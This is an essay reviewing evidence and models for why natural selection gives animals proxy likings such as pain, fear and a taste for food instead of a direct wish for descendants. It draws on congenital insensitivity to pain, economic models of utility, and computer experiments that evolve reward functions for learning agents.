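People without pain can learn what damages their bodies. The older children in the Pakistani families knew which actions would normally hurt, and pretended to be in pain after football tackles. Adults with the condition can follow rules about hot pans and sharp knives, and their doctors encourage them to. If this knowledge were enough to protect them, they would be injured hardly more often than other people once they had learned the rules.

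Protecting a child who cannot feel pain takes a lot of work. GeneReviews recommends that parents check the child for injuries every day, with dental checks at least every six months, eye examinations at least once a year, and X-rays of vulnerable joints every one to three years. It also advises against jumping and contact sports. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* (Zhang, Malik Sharif and colleagues, 2016) describes lifelong vigilance by the parents and later by the patient.

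People who can't feel pain often learn about a danger too late. A baby with this condition can bite off part of its tongue before anyone can explain why it shouldn't. An adult who knows the danger still has to notice it each time. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy in a Patient With Congenital Insensitivity* describes a 42-year-old man who often burned his fingers on his own cigarettes. In his thirties, repeated small injuries and painless fractures left several of his joints swollen, unstable and deformed. Someone who feels pain would have rested those joints or shifted weight off them without thinking about it.

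The surgeon Paul Brand tried to warn people of harm they couldn't feel because leprosy or diabetes had damaged their nerves. In a five-year, US federally funded project, he planned to put electronic sensors in their gloves and socks (Los Angeles Times, 1996). Brand later wrote in a memoir that patients ignored warning lights and sounds. When his team used electric shocks instead, patients switched the device off before doing anything that would trigger one. Information about harm wasn't enough to change their behaviour when they could ignore or disable the signal.

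These cases support the argument of Hubinger and colleagues but don't test it exactly, because people who can't feel pain reason about injury rather than about their reproductive success. That is a far easier problem, and they have help from relatives and doctors who do feel pain. Even so, knowledge is a slow and incomplete replacement for pain.

### Why most alarms can be false

Pain doesn't track damage exactly. Most people start to feel pain when their skin reaches about 43 to 45°C, but skin at 44°C takes about six hours to burn. Fear is even less exact, since animals often run from harmless noises.

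Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that many such errors are what a well-designed defence should produce. Suppose an animal hears a rustle that may be a lion. Running away costs *C*<sub>R</sub> whether or not the lion is there, and failing to run from a real lion costs *C*<sub>D</sub>. If the probability of a lion is *p*, staying put costs *pC*<sub>D</sub> on average. The animal should therefore run whenever

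*p* > *C*<sub>R</sub> / *C*<sub>D</sub>.

If running does 1 unit of harm and a lion attack does 1,000, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 0.1%. Suppose it hears 1,000 rustles, each with a 0.2% chance of being a lion. Running every time does 1,000 units of harm in total. Ignoring every rustle leads to two attacks on average, which do 2,000. The animal does better to run every time, even though about 998 of its 1,000 escapes are from nothing.

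Nesse assumes that running away uses 100 calories and that failing to run from a lion does harm equivalent to 10,000, so the animal should run if the chance of a lion is at least 1%. He concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms, but this is true only if every noise has exactly a 1% chance of being a lion. Suppose the animal hears 90 faint rustles with a 1% chance of being a lion and 10 growls with a 50% chance. It should run from all of them, and about six of the 100 noises will be lions, so 94% of the alarms are false. An animal that follows the same rule but hears mostly growls will have far fewer false alarms.

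The formula also assumes that running always works. If running prevents only half of the harm, the threshold doubles, because the same effort brings half the benefit. Better information reduces false alarms without making the animal less safe, because an animal that can tell a lion's footsteps from the wind can ignore the wind.

The principle has a practical use in medicine. Pain, fever, vomiting and coughing protect the body, but Nesse argues that doctors can often block them safely because the body tends to respond more strongly than a particular situation requires. Blocking them is not always safe, since patients who take too much cough medicine after surgery can develop pneumonia.

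Someone could use this idea to explain away any excessive response by imagining a harm large enough to justify it. To test the principle, researchers need to estimate the fitness losses and probabilities separately, then check whether animals respond near the predicted threshold. Still, a single false alarm isn't evidence that pain or fear is a bad proxy, because fitness depends on the rule's average result over many occasions.

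### Is chronic pain a failure?

Doctors usually call pain chronic if it lasts or keeps returning for more than three months. Surveys suggest that about one adult in five has it. The smoke-detector principle applies most easily to alarms that are brief and do little harm. It applies less easily to chronic pain, which can disturb sleep, limit movement and stop people working for years after an injury has healed.

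Some increase in sensitivity after an injury is useful. A burnt hand hurts in warm water, which encourages its owner to protect it while it heals. In 2014 Robyn Crook and colleagues tested whether this sensitivity also protects animals from predators. They gave squid a minor arm injury and put them in a tank with black sea bass, which began to pursue injured squid from further away than healthy ones. Injured squid survived less often than healthy squid. Those given an anaesthetic during the injury, which prevented the increase in sensitivity, survived least often.

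Edgar Walters, a researcher on that study, has since suggested that lasting pain may have a similar origin. An animal that has lost a limb may remain an easy target for the rest of its life, so permanent vigilance could improve its chances of survival. On this view, chronic pain in people comes from a mechanism that once increased fitness, even if it no longer benefits them.

In a 2019 article, Nesse and the neuroscientist Jay Schulkin put more emphasis on failures of the pain system. They suggested that selection favoured a system that becomes more sensitive after repeated damage, because repeated damage indicates that the earlier pain was too weak to prevent it. Such a system can enter a loop in which pain and sensitivity increase each other. These faults may also have persisted because selection is weak at late ages, although chronic pain is common in younger adults too.

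The squid experiment supports the claim that heightened sensitivity is useful soon after an injury, but it doesn't show that pain lasting for years has ever increased fitness. To show that, researchers would have to find that severely injured animals survive or reproduce better if they remain sensitive for months or years.

At least some chronic pain looks like a fault. *Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Wheeler, Lee and colleagues, 2014) describes a 37-year-old woman born without a working form of a sodium channel needed to feel pain from injuries. As a child she had injured her tongue and corneas, burned herself and broken bones without feeling pain. After giving birth, she developed symptoms that she described as pain and that resembled the pain of nerve damage. Her nervous system could evidently produce lasting pain even though it had never warned her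 of an injury.

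## Why would selection build in a liking for food rather than a wish for descendants?

An animal can learn to avoid injury from pain long before it could learn to from a count of its descendants. But people also plan ahead, and a person who wanted only descendants could treat food as a means to that end, as people treat money as a means of buying other things. Economists have asked why human preferences don't work like this. In economics, a utility function gives a number to each thing a person might do or get, and the person chooses whatever has the highest expected number. If selection favours people who leave more descendants, the simplest utility function would be the number of descendants.

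One answer treats selection as a designer that can change what an animal wants but can't pass on the reasons. The game theorist Ken Binmore compared this to a principal-agent problem in economics. The owner of a firm (the principal) hires a manager (the agent) who knows more about the daily business, so the owner leaves many decisions to the manager and writes a contract that rewards good results. In Binmore's comparison, selection is the owner and the animal is the manager. The animal can see where the deer are this morning, while its genes reflect what happened to thousands of generations that ate meat or went without. An owner could tell the manager what she knows, but selection has no easy way to give an animal facts about nutrition. It can instead make the animal enjoy meat.

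"Designer" is shorthand here for the spread of whichever heritable likings lead to the most offspring.

### When is it useful to like an act for its own sake?

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reduce an animal's life to one decision, in which the animal accepts or rejects an option, such as eating something. It survives and reproduces with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. Both probabilities vary from case to case, and the animal does best to accept whenever *p* is higher than *q*.

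The animal can't see *p* or *q*. It gets a noisy signal of each, such as the smell of the meat or the state of its own reserves, and turns each signal into an estimated probability. The difference between the two estimates, δ, is the gain it expects from accepting. The model's main restriction is that the animal must use the same rule for both signals, even if one is much more reliable than the other.

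Success has a utility of 1, failure has a utility of 0, and the act of accepting food has a utility of *y*. The animal accepts when *y* + δ is positive, where δ is how much it thinks eating will change its chance of success. If *y* is zero, it eats only because it thinks eating will help it reproduce. If *y* is 0.1, it will eat even when it thinks eating lowers its chance of success by nine percentage points.

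Suppose the animal's estimates are right on average, so that when it expects a gain of three points, the true gain averages three points. The best *y* is then zero. Given its signals, the animal already accepts every option that is likely to help it and rejects every option that is likely to harm it, so a liking for the act would only make it accept some harmful options. It will still make mistakes because its signals are noisy, but a liking for food could not reduce them.

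A liking for food can correct for errors in an animal's estimates. Suppose that when the animal expects a gain of δ from eating, the true gain averages 0.02 + 0.5δ. If it expects a gain of 0.10, it is too optimistic, because the true gain averages 0.07, but it is still right to eat. If it expects a gain of −0.01, it is too pessimistic, and without a liking it refuses food that would add 0.015 on average. The true gain averages zero when δ is −0.04, so the best strength for the liking, *y*, is 0.04, which makes the animal indifferent at that point. This holds even if the animal usually overestimates the value of eating, because only its errors in close decisions affect what it does.

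Strictly, a *y* of zero requires only that the estimates be right on average when the animal is indifferent. An animal with faulty estimates could meet this condition by luck, but would fail to meet it after almost any small change in its circumstances. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore conclude that utility for outcomes alone is best if, and "generically" only if, the animal processes its signals flawlessly.

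The best *y* depends on the animal's errors as well as on the value of the act. An animal that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship, but an animal whose estimates contain little information needs a strong liking. If the true gain averaged 0.02 + 0.05δ, the best *y* would be 0.4, and the animal would hardly ever refuse. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that blinking is an example, since people can put it off for only a few seconds and rarely have reliable information that they should put it off.

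### Why a better rule isn't enough

Selection could also improve the rule that turns signals into estimates, but Samuelson and Swinkels show that a liking would still be needed if the animal had to use one rule for everything. In one of their examples, an animal sees *p* exactly, and *p* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. *q* is always one third, but the animal's signal of *q* is pure noise, also equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

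With no liking for the act, the animal accepts whenever the signal for accepting is higher than the signal for rejecting, and it succeeds 50% of the time. Changing how it turns signals into estimates doesn't change its choices, as long as higher signals still give higher estimates. If its estimates equal its signals, the best *y* is one third. The animal then refuses fewer of the options that would have helped, and succeeds about 52.5% of the time. An animal that knew *q* was one third would need no liking and would succeed about 55.6% of the time, so the liking recovers a little under half of the success lost by not knowing *q*.

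### Temptation

One liking may also have to serve in several situations. Suppose that eating a piece of meat in front of an animal would raise its chance of success by 0.05, but the animal judges that it would lower the chance by 0.03, perhaps because food has been plentiful for years and it underestimates the risk of famine. Hunting for the same kind of meat is dangerous and would lower the chance by 0.01, which the animal judges to be 0.02. The animal will eat the meat in front of it only if *y*, the pleasure of eating, is above 0.03, and it will avoid the hunt only if *y* is below 0.02. Since *y* is the same in both cases, no single value leads to the right decision in both.

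Samuelson and Swinkels expect such conflicts to be common, because hunters can learn more about hunting than about famine. Herds move and hunting methods change within a lifetime, so a hunter who thinks a trip is too dangerous is often right. The risk of famine has been much more stable over evolutionary time, and a few good years are weak evidence that it has gone away.

A second utility, *z*, for refusing food that the animal can plainly see or smell can solve the problem. If *y* is 0.01 and *z* is −0.03, the animal makes both decisions correctly. Eating the meat at hand is worth 0.01 − 0.03, or −0.02, which is better than the −0.03 for refusing it, so the animal eats. Hunting is worth 0.01 − 0.02, or −0.01, which is worse than the 0 for staying away, so it stays away.

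Samuelson and Swinkels use the penalty for refusing to explain temptation. With the same numbers, a person who walks into a steakhouse eats the steak and ends up with −0.02, because refusing would leave her with −0.03. She could have had 0 by staying at home. A stricter dieter, who judges the steak at −0.06, would get −0.05 from eating it, so she refuses and gets −0.03. She therefore has a reason to avoid the steakhouse even if she is certain that she would resist.

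Economists often explain weak self-control by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that this doesn't easily explain why dieters shouldn't shop when they are hungry, since much of the food they buy is for later days. They also think present bias may be another response to poor information, because it gives the immediate pleasure of eating more weight than the animal's beliefs about the consequences.

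The push towards accepting should usually be stronger where the animal's information is less useful. In one example, the average chance of success is 9/16 for accepting and 1/2 for rejecting. If the chance for accepting varies between 1/8 and 1, the best push is 1/8. If it varies only between 3/8 and 3/4, the best push is 3/8, because an animal that thinks the option is bad is then more likely to be wrong. Samuelson and Swinkels also construct an exception, in which the animal needs no push in the situation where its information is less useful.

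Their paper explains how temptation could increase fitness, but doesn't test whether people judge food on the table less accurately than food they would have to hunt. Much of its support comes from familiar experiences, such as finding cashews harder to resist in a bowl than in the pantry. A simpler theory, in which the sight of food increases appetite, would fit many of the same experiences.

### Which dangers should animals fear?

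The same reasoning suggests that fear should be strongest where experience can't correct a mistake in time. Samuelson and Swinkels compare snakes with mushrooms. Suppose that each crossing of a snake-infested swamp has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills 2 people in 1,000 and makes the rest seriously ill.

Eating one mushroom is twice as dangerous as crossing the swamp once. But someone who wrongly believes the mushrooms are safe will almost certainly fall ill, survive and stop eating them. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no warning, and has a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. Selection can therefore favour a fear of snakes that persists even when the person has reason to think a swamp is safe.

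### Rayo and Robson on ancestral and local information

In these examples the animal misjudges its chances because its one rule can't suit every signal. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) show that an animal that reasons perfectly from what it knows would also benefit from a liking for food if it lacked information that selection had already used. They revised the working paper until 2014, but it doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal.

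Rayo and Robson distinguish two kinds of information that the best action depends on. Ancestral information, *s* (no longer the selection coefficient), is about what stays constant over evolutionary time, such as the energy in fatty food. Local information, *t*, is about what an animal finds out for itself, such as the position and strength of its prey.

If animals were born knowing *s*, they would do best wishing only for offspring, because they could work out how to have them. But people aren't born knowing, for example, that the match between two parents' immune systems affects their children's fitness. Selection could instead build in a utility function that depends on every detail of *t*, with a utility of 1 for the best action in each circumstance and 0 for every other action. The animal would then be an automaton with an immense list of responses. Rayo and Robson consider it more realistic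 that the animal doesn't know *s* and that its likings don't change with *t*.

They prove that a utility function of the following form is then optimal:

*U* = fitness + α(*x*, *s*)

Here *x* is the animal's action, and α is an extra liking or dislike for that action that depends on ancestral information. The animal uses only *t* to predict the results of its actions, yet it chooses the same action as an animal that knew both *s* and *t*. The proof assumes, roughly, that higher values of *s* and *t* each make more of the action worthwhile.

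Suppose an animal is deciding how much fat to eat. Fitness is −(*x* − σ)², where *x* is the amount it eats and σ is the best amount, which it doesn't know. Ancestral information suggests 100 grams and local information suggests 60. Ancestral information is three times as precise, so its share of the total precision, λ, is 3/4. The best estimate from both sources is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60, or 90 grams. Rayo and Robson's utility function for this case is

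*U* = −(*x* − σ)² − (λ/(1 − λ))(*x* − *s*)²

An animal that cared only about fitness would eat 60 grams, because it has only local information. The second term makes it dislike any departure from 100 grams, with a weight of 3 when λ is 3/4. Together, the two terms lead the animal to eat 90 grams, although it doesn't know why it wants more than 60.

If local information were three times as precise as ancestral information, λ would be 1/4, the second term would have a weight of 1/3, and the animal would eat 70 grams. If local information were perfect, the second term would disappear and a wish for offspring would be enough. If local information were useless, the animal would eat 100 grams.

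An animal's liking for a food is therefore stronger the less the animal knows about how that food affects its fitness. Rayo and Robson make this the main claim of the later version of their paper, against the common view that people like things in proportion to how much those things increase fitness.

Rayo and Robson's earlier draft gives the example of a hiker on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, who worries more about polar bears than about rivers. A single river is less dangerous than a single bear, but the hiker meets so many rivers that they are the greater danger overall. Rayo and Robson argue that people rarely have a good reason to approach a large carnivore, so ancestral information about bears is usually right. People often do have a good reason to cross a river, and whether they should depends on what they can see on the spot. The example is an anecdote, and the draft gives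 no accident figures.

### Learning from other animals

Ancestral information can also affect how much an animal learns by watching others. Psychologists have found that monkeys show no inborn fear of snakes, but readily learn to fear them after seeing another monkey act afraid of one. It is much harder to teach them to fear flowers this way.

Rayo and Robson extend their quadratic example to two animals that choose in turn. The first animal's choice reflects both ancestral information and its own local information. If ancestral information is as precise as each animal's local information, the second animal should give a weight of 2/3 to the first animal's choice and 1/3 to its own local information. If ancestral information is eight times as precise, the weights become 9/10 and 1/10. On this account, a monkey copies another monkey's fear of snakes because ancestral information about snakes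 is much better than ancestral information about flowers.

This result fits the experiments, but so do simpler explanations. Selection might, for example, have made monkeys pay more attention to snakes than to flowers. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to measure how precise ancestral and local information is for a range of dangers, then check whether animals copy one another by the predicted amounts.

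### Robson on why offspring are a poor guide

Both models explain why an animal should like food, but neither fully explains why it should lack a wish for descendants. In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, the animal values success as well as eating, and Rayo and Robson's formula adds a liking for food to a concern for fitness. Rayo and Robson note, however, that because fitness depends on the action and the state of the world, their formula can be rewritten so that the animal's utility depends on those two things without referring to offspring.

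A more direct reason, given in Robson's *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), is that an individual has too few offspring to judge its choices by them. For the same reason, a child cannot learn to avoid stubbing its toes by counting its children.

Robson and Robalino (2025) give an example with two options in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3. An animal that doesn't know which is better tries each once, then commits to the one that produced more offspring, or picks at random if they tied. In these trials, A produces more offspring with probability 4/9, the options tie with probability 4/9, and B produces more with probability 1/9. The animal therefore commits to A only two thirds of the time.

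After committing, such animals average 14/9, or about 1.56, offspring, while animals with an inborn liking for A average 5/3, or about 1.67. If the trials themselves make no difference, the inborn liking gives an advantage of about 7%. Under the haploid rule, this advantage would take the liking from 1% of the population to 99% in about 133 generations.

An inborn liking works only while the thing an animal likes remains a good choice. A liking for one patch of berries would be useless if the patch were bare the next year. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) proposes that animals inherit a liking for food and learn where to find it. He models this as a two-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler has to learn which of two slot machines pays better.

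In the model, each choice leads to a rate of food consumption, which in turn leads to a rate of producing offspring. An animal that values food according to the offspring it usually leads to can adapt quickly with a simple rule of thumb, without forming any beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proves a converse, that any rule that produces the best result however the food is distributed must lead the animal to act as if it valued food in this way.

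Food is a better guide than offspring because an animal gets much more evidence about it. Suppose a bird finds berries on 60% of its visits to one patch and 40% of its visits to another. After 50 visits to each, it has about a 97% chance of having found berries more often in the better patch. It could make those visits long before it had raised 50 broods.

A utility function also takes less information to specify than a list of choices. An animal would need 4,950 instructions to choose correctly between every pair of 100 foods. With a utility function, it would need only 100 values, one for each food, and a way of comparing them. Robson compares these values to the scores that a chess program gives to pieces, which it uses because it can't follow every line of play to the end of the game.

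Robson also argues that likings probably evolved before advanced reasoning, because the brain's reward centres are in evolutionarily older structures than those that do most deliberate planning. Animals would then have liked food long before any of them could represent a descendant as a goal. This helps to explain both why they like food and why they lack a wish for descendants, although it shows only that the liking evolved first.

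### What happens when ancestral conditions change?

These explanations all assume that the link between food and fitness stayed the same long enough for selection to shape what animals like. In Rayo and Robson's example, suppose conditions change so that the best amount of fat is 60 grams. The animal's local information is correct, but selection shaped its liking when the best amount was about 100 grams.

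With λ at 3/4, the animal still eats 90 grams, which is 30 too many, and its fitness is 900 units below the maximum. With λ at 1/4, it eats 70 grams and loses only 100 units. Strong likings served ancestors best because ancestral information was so reliable, but they do the most harm after a change of this kind.

### How good a designer is selection?

Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, explain that it is reasonable to treat selection as a designer when utility functions are heritable, mutation produces a wide enough range of them, and the fitness of each does not depend on how common the others are. Selection then increases average fitness until the best utility function dominates the population.

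The last condition often fails. An animal's liking for food may affect its fitness in much the same way whatever its neighbours prefer, but the effect of a liking for fighting depends on how its neighbours respond, as in the hawk-dove game. The designer model is therefore more convincing for hunger and fear of heights than for ambition or jealousy.

Even for food, selection is unlikely to find the exact optimum. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can improve a liking in small steps, such as making an animal like meat slightly more, without needing a large, lucky mutation. But the benefit of each step shrinks as the liking approaches its best value. In their example where the best *y* is one third, an animal with a *y* of 0.3 succeeds 52.45% of the time, compared with 52.47% at the optimum. Genetic drift in a small population would overwhelm the optimum's relative advantage of about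 0.04%. The models predict the direction and rough size of a liking better than its exact value.

The brain also limits the design. Robson and Samuelson assume that pleasure has physical upper and lower limits and that animals often choose wrongly between options that feel almost equally good. Suppose an animal can distinguish 100 levels of pleasure. If those levels cover meals from 0 to 1,000 calories, it can't reliably tell apart meals that differ by less than 10 calories. If they cover only meals from 400 to 600 calories, it can notice a difference of 2.

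Selection would therefore favour a scale of pleasure that shifts to suit the choices an animal is likely to face next. Robson and Samuelson use this to explain why people overestimate how happy a choice will make them. People who think about moving to California often expect to be much happier there, but Californians are no happier than other Americans. In their model, a successful first choice raises the standard by which a person judges later results. People who foresaw this change would have less reason to make a good first choice, so selection favours people who don't foresee it. An animal's expectations of pleasure can thus lead it to choose well even when they are wrong.

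### Could better knowledge make proxies unnecessary?

In both Samuelson and Swinkels' model and Rayo and Robson's, an animal with all the relevant information and flawless reasoning would need only a wish for offspring. Real animals fall short of this, so a liking for proxies such as food is useful to them. They may still need these proxies even if their knowledge partly improves.

Samuelson and Swinkels give an example in which the animal's signal about rejecting an option is pure noise and the true chance of success after rejecting is 1/6. If the signal about accepting is also pure noise, *y* should be at least 1, so that the animal always accepts. As its information about accepting improves, the best *y* falls, but only to 2/3. An animal that knew exactly what eating would do for it could still need a strong liking for food if it didn't know what going without would do.

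Samuelson and Swinkels concede that no real animal uses a single rule for every signal. Their argument requires only that an animal has fewer rules than the situations it faces, which is much easier to accept. More rules and more inborn knowledge would also have drawbacks, because human brains use a lot of energy and babies' large heads make childbirth more dangerous.

Some knowledge is also much harder to build in than a liking. If people who like carrots a little more have healthier children, the liking can spread however complicated the chemistry is. For people to be born understanding vitamin A, selection would have to build a great many facts into the brain in a form it could use. One person could not easily learn by trial and error how each nutrient affects a pregnancy, either.

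People have since learned many of the missing facts from science, but they still have the likings. A person who knows she doesn't need an extra 20 pounds of fat for the winter may still want the food that would provide it. Samuelson and Swinkels say people should resist such a desire where conditions have clearly changed, but should otherwise treat a strong feeling as possible evidence that something is good or bad for them. For example, scientists discovered only recently that some of the foods pregnant women come to dislike contain toxins that can cross the placenta.

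## What reward functions evolve in computer simulations?

The economic models imply that an animal with incomplete knowledge does better if it likes food for its own sake. Biologists can't easily test this, because they can't give otherwise identical rats different likings and compare how many descendants they leave. Researchers can run a similar test on a computer by building a simple world, putting learners in it, and letting an outer process determine what the learners find rewarding.

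An early study, Ackley and Littman's *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), tested whether learning could work with natural selection as the only feedback. Each simulated animal, or agent, inherited two neural networks. One chose its actions, and the other rated how good its situation was. According to Abrantes and colleagues, the second network stayed fixed throughout the agent's life, while learning adjusted the first according to the second's ratings. Learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. A network's ratings are hard to translate into a list of likes and dislikes, whereas later researchers used rewards that can be written in a line or two.

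### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function would lead a given learner to the highest fitness. An outer search tries many reward functions. For each one, it places an agent in environments drawn at random from a set, lets the agent learn from that reward for a whole life, and scores the life with a separate measure of fitness. The best reward function is

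*r*<sup>∗</sup> = arg max<sub>*r*</sub> E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *h* is everything that happens in one life under reward function *r*, *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over environments and chance events. The agent learns only from *r* and never receives *F*.

The candidate reward functions always include one that copies fitness. If fitness is the number of children, this reward is 1 for each birth and 0 for everything else. The best reward therefore can't do worse than the fitness-based one. Only experiments can show whether it does better, by how much, and what it rewards.

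### A reward for water

In the first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares. Walls with gaps divide the grid into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water, but the corners differ between environments. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, and hunger returns one step after each meal. Drinking doesn't directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step.

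The agent used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation and corrects those estimates with prediction errors. The outer search tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one gave 0.5 or 1.0 for having just eaten, −0.01 for being hungry, and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty.

Thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04, although the fitness measure ignores thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst, but agents rewarded too much for avoiding thirst didn't eat often enough.

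Agents needed water in every environment, so the outer search could build that need into the reward, but the location of the water varied, so each agent had to learn it for itself. There is the same division between ancestral and local information in Rayo and Robson's model.

Singh and colleagues tried every reward on a list of 3,240, which natural selection can't do. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, instead used genetic programming, which evolves small computer programs. In the same world, and with the same information about hunger and thirst, it found a reward that beat the best one on the list. Adding two or four irrelevant random numbers to the information slowed the search only slightly. Niekum described these results as early.

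### A reward for opening boxes

The 2009 paper included a second experiment, which Singh and colleagues reported more fully in 2010. It uses the same grid, but with boxes in two of the four corners, which gives six possible environments. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat then or the food escapes. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 on each step. Fitness is the number of meals in a lifetime.

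In one condition, agents live for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contain food. In the other, they live for 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first half. This empty period represents a childhood in which an animal can play but cannot directly raise its fitness.

The agents again used Q-learning. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions that depended on hunger and on the state of the boxes, and compared their average results over 200 sampled environments. A fitness-based reward could take only two values, one for having just eaten and one for everything else.

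| Situation | Best reward, food throughout | Fitness-based, food throughout | Best reward, food in second half | Fitness-based, food in second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
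| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, agents with the best reward ate more meals than agents with the best fitness-based reward, although Singh and colleagues showed the totals only as curves. The best reward encouraged agents to open boxes for the sake of opening them. When food was always available, opening a box earned 0.1 or 0.2 even before the agent ate. When food came only in the second half, opening a box reduced the penalty for being hungry from 0.05 to 0.01. These agents spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes and could eat efficiently as soon as food appeared. Agents with the fitness-based reward had to learn then that opening a box leads to food.

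Agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Agents with some other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time, but they often opened a box without stopping to eat.

The small penalties for hunger in the fitness-based rewards are meant to help the agent learn. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which behaviour earns the most, but it can change how the agent explores. Suppose the agent's estimates of each action's value start at zero, its learning rate is 0.5, and each hungry step costs 0.01. If it goes north and stays hungry, its estimate for going north falls to −0.005. The untried actions are still at zero, so it tries one of those next. A fitness-based reward that gave 0 for hunger did much worse, which shows that two rewards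 can favour the same behaviour in the long run and still produce very different results within a lifetime.

### A reward for novelty

Singh and colleagues added a third experiment in 2010. The agent is a bird on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors that join at one end. A worm lies at the far end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when they are on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the far end of another corridor. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

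This agent builds a model of its world from experience and plans ahead with it at every step. However, its model uses only what the bird can observe at the moment, so it doesn't take into account which corridors the bird has just found empty. The reward function has two parts:

*r* = β<sub>F</sub>φ<sub>F</sub> + β<sub>c</sub>(1 − 1/*c*)

Here φ<sub>F</sub> is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. The second part of the reward is zero if the bird repeats an action after one step, half of β<sub>c</sub> after two steps, and 90% of β<sub>c</sub> after ten. The outer search chose the two weights.

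| Reward | Weight on eating, β<sub>F</sub> | Weight on novelty, β<sub>c</sub> | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

A bird with the fitness-based reward ate about one worm in its life. Its model predicted worms in places where it had found them before, and the bird got stuck. Even random movement did about 56 times better. The best reward function put most of its weight on novelty, which kept the bird checking one corridor after another, but it still had to include some reward for eating. Without that, the bird would have eaten only by accident, even when standing on a worm.

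The gap between 1 and 409 depends on the choice of learner. The learner used here always followed its plan and chose at random only between equally good actions, so all its exploration had to come from the reward. An agent that sometimes acted at random even when one action looked best would probably have done better with the fitness-based reward.

### When would a fitness-based reward be enough?

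The best reward differed from fitness in all three worlds, and a further experiment shows that this difference can depend on the learner's limits. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) used the same corridors but let the bird see where the worm was. They varied how many steps ahead it could plan, from zero to nine. Finding a way to get food never required planning more than eight steps ahead.

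A bird that looked no steps ahead moved at random whatever its reward was. A bird that looked eight or more steps ahead behaved optimally with only a reward for eating. Between these extremes, adding a reward for novelty helped a great deal, in some cases as much as looking two steps further ahead. When the worm was further away than the bird could look ahead, a bird rewarded only for eating had no reason to prefer one direction to another, whereas a bird also rewarded for novelty went somewhere it hadn't been recently.

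Sorg and colleagues also repeated the version in which the bird can't see distant worms. Over 200,000 steps, the bird got 0.0745 worms per step with the best combination of rewards for eating and novelty. That was about 65% of the 0.1153 that a better learner got by keeping track of where the worm might be and planning with that knowledge.

The effect of a longer life is less certain. Singh and colleagues argue that a simple fitness-based reward would lead to the best behaviour if the agent lived long enough, its world stayed the same, and its learning method was sure to find that behaviour eventually. Even then, fitness depends on the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning, so a reward that speeds up learning could still be better. None of their experiments changed lifespan alone. In the boxes world, the agents that lived twice as long also had to wait for food, so either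 change could explain why the best rewards differed.

Engineers already used extra rewards, called shaping rewards, to speed up learning. These don't change which behaviour is best, and their influence fades with experience. They wouldn't have been enough in either the boxes world or the corridors, because the learner needed a lasting interest in something other than food. In the boxes world, a temporary reward for opening boxes might have faded before any food appeared. In the corridors, the bird had to keep exploring all its life.

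### Rewards that evolve through births and deaths

Singh and colleagues chose the winning reward by comparing average scores. In Kanagawa and Doya (2024), *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, nobody scores the agents. They live together in a walled two-dimensional space, eat to gain energy, and use energy to stay alive and to move. Agents with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die, and the risk of death also rises with age. Each child has one parent, from which it receives energy and a slightly mutated copy of the reward function:

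reward = *w*<sub>food</sub> × (food eaten) + 0.01 × *w*<sub>act</sub> × (force of movement)

The two weights can range from −10 to 10 and start close to zero. They stay fixed throughout an agent's life, while reinforcement learning changes its behaviour. Newborns begin with randomly set neural networks, so they don't inherit what their parents learned. Each run started with 50 agents and lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. The population usually stayed between 130 and 150.

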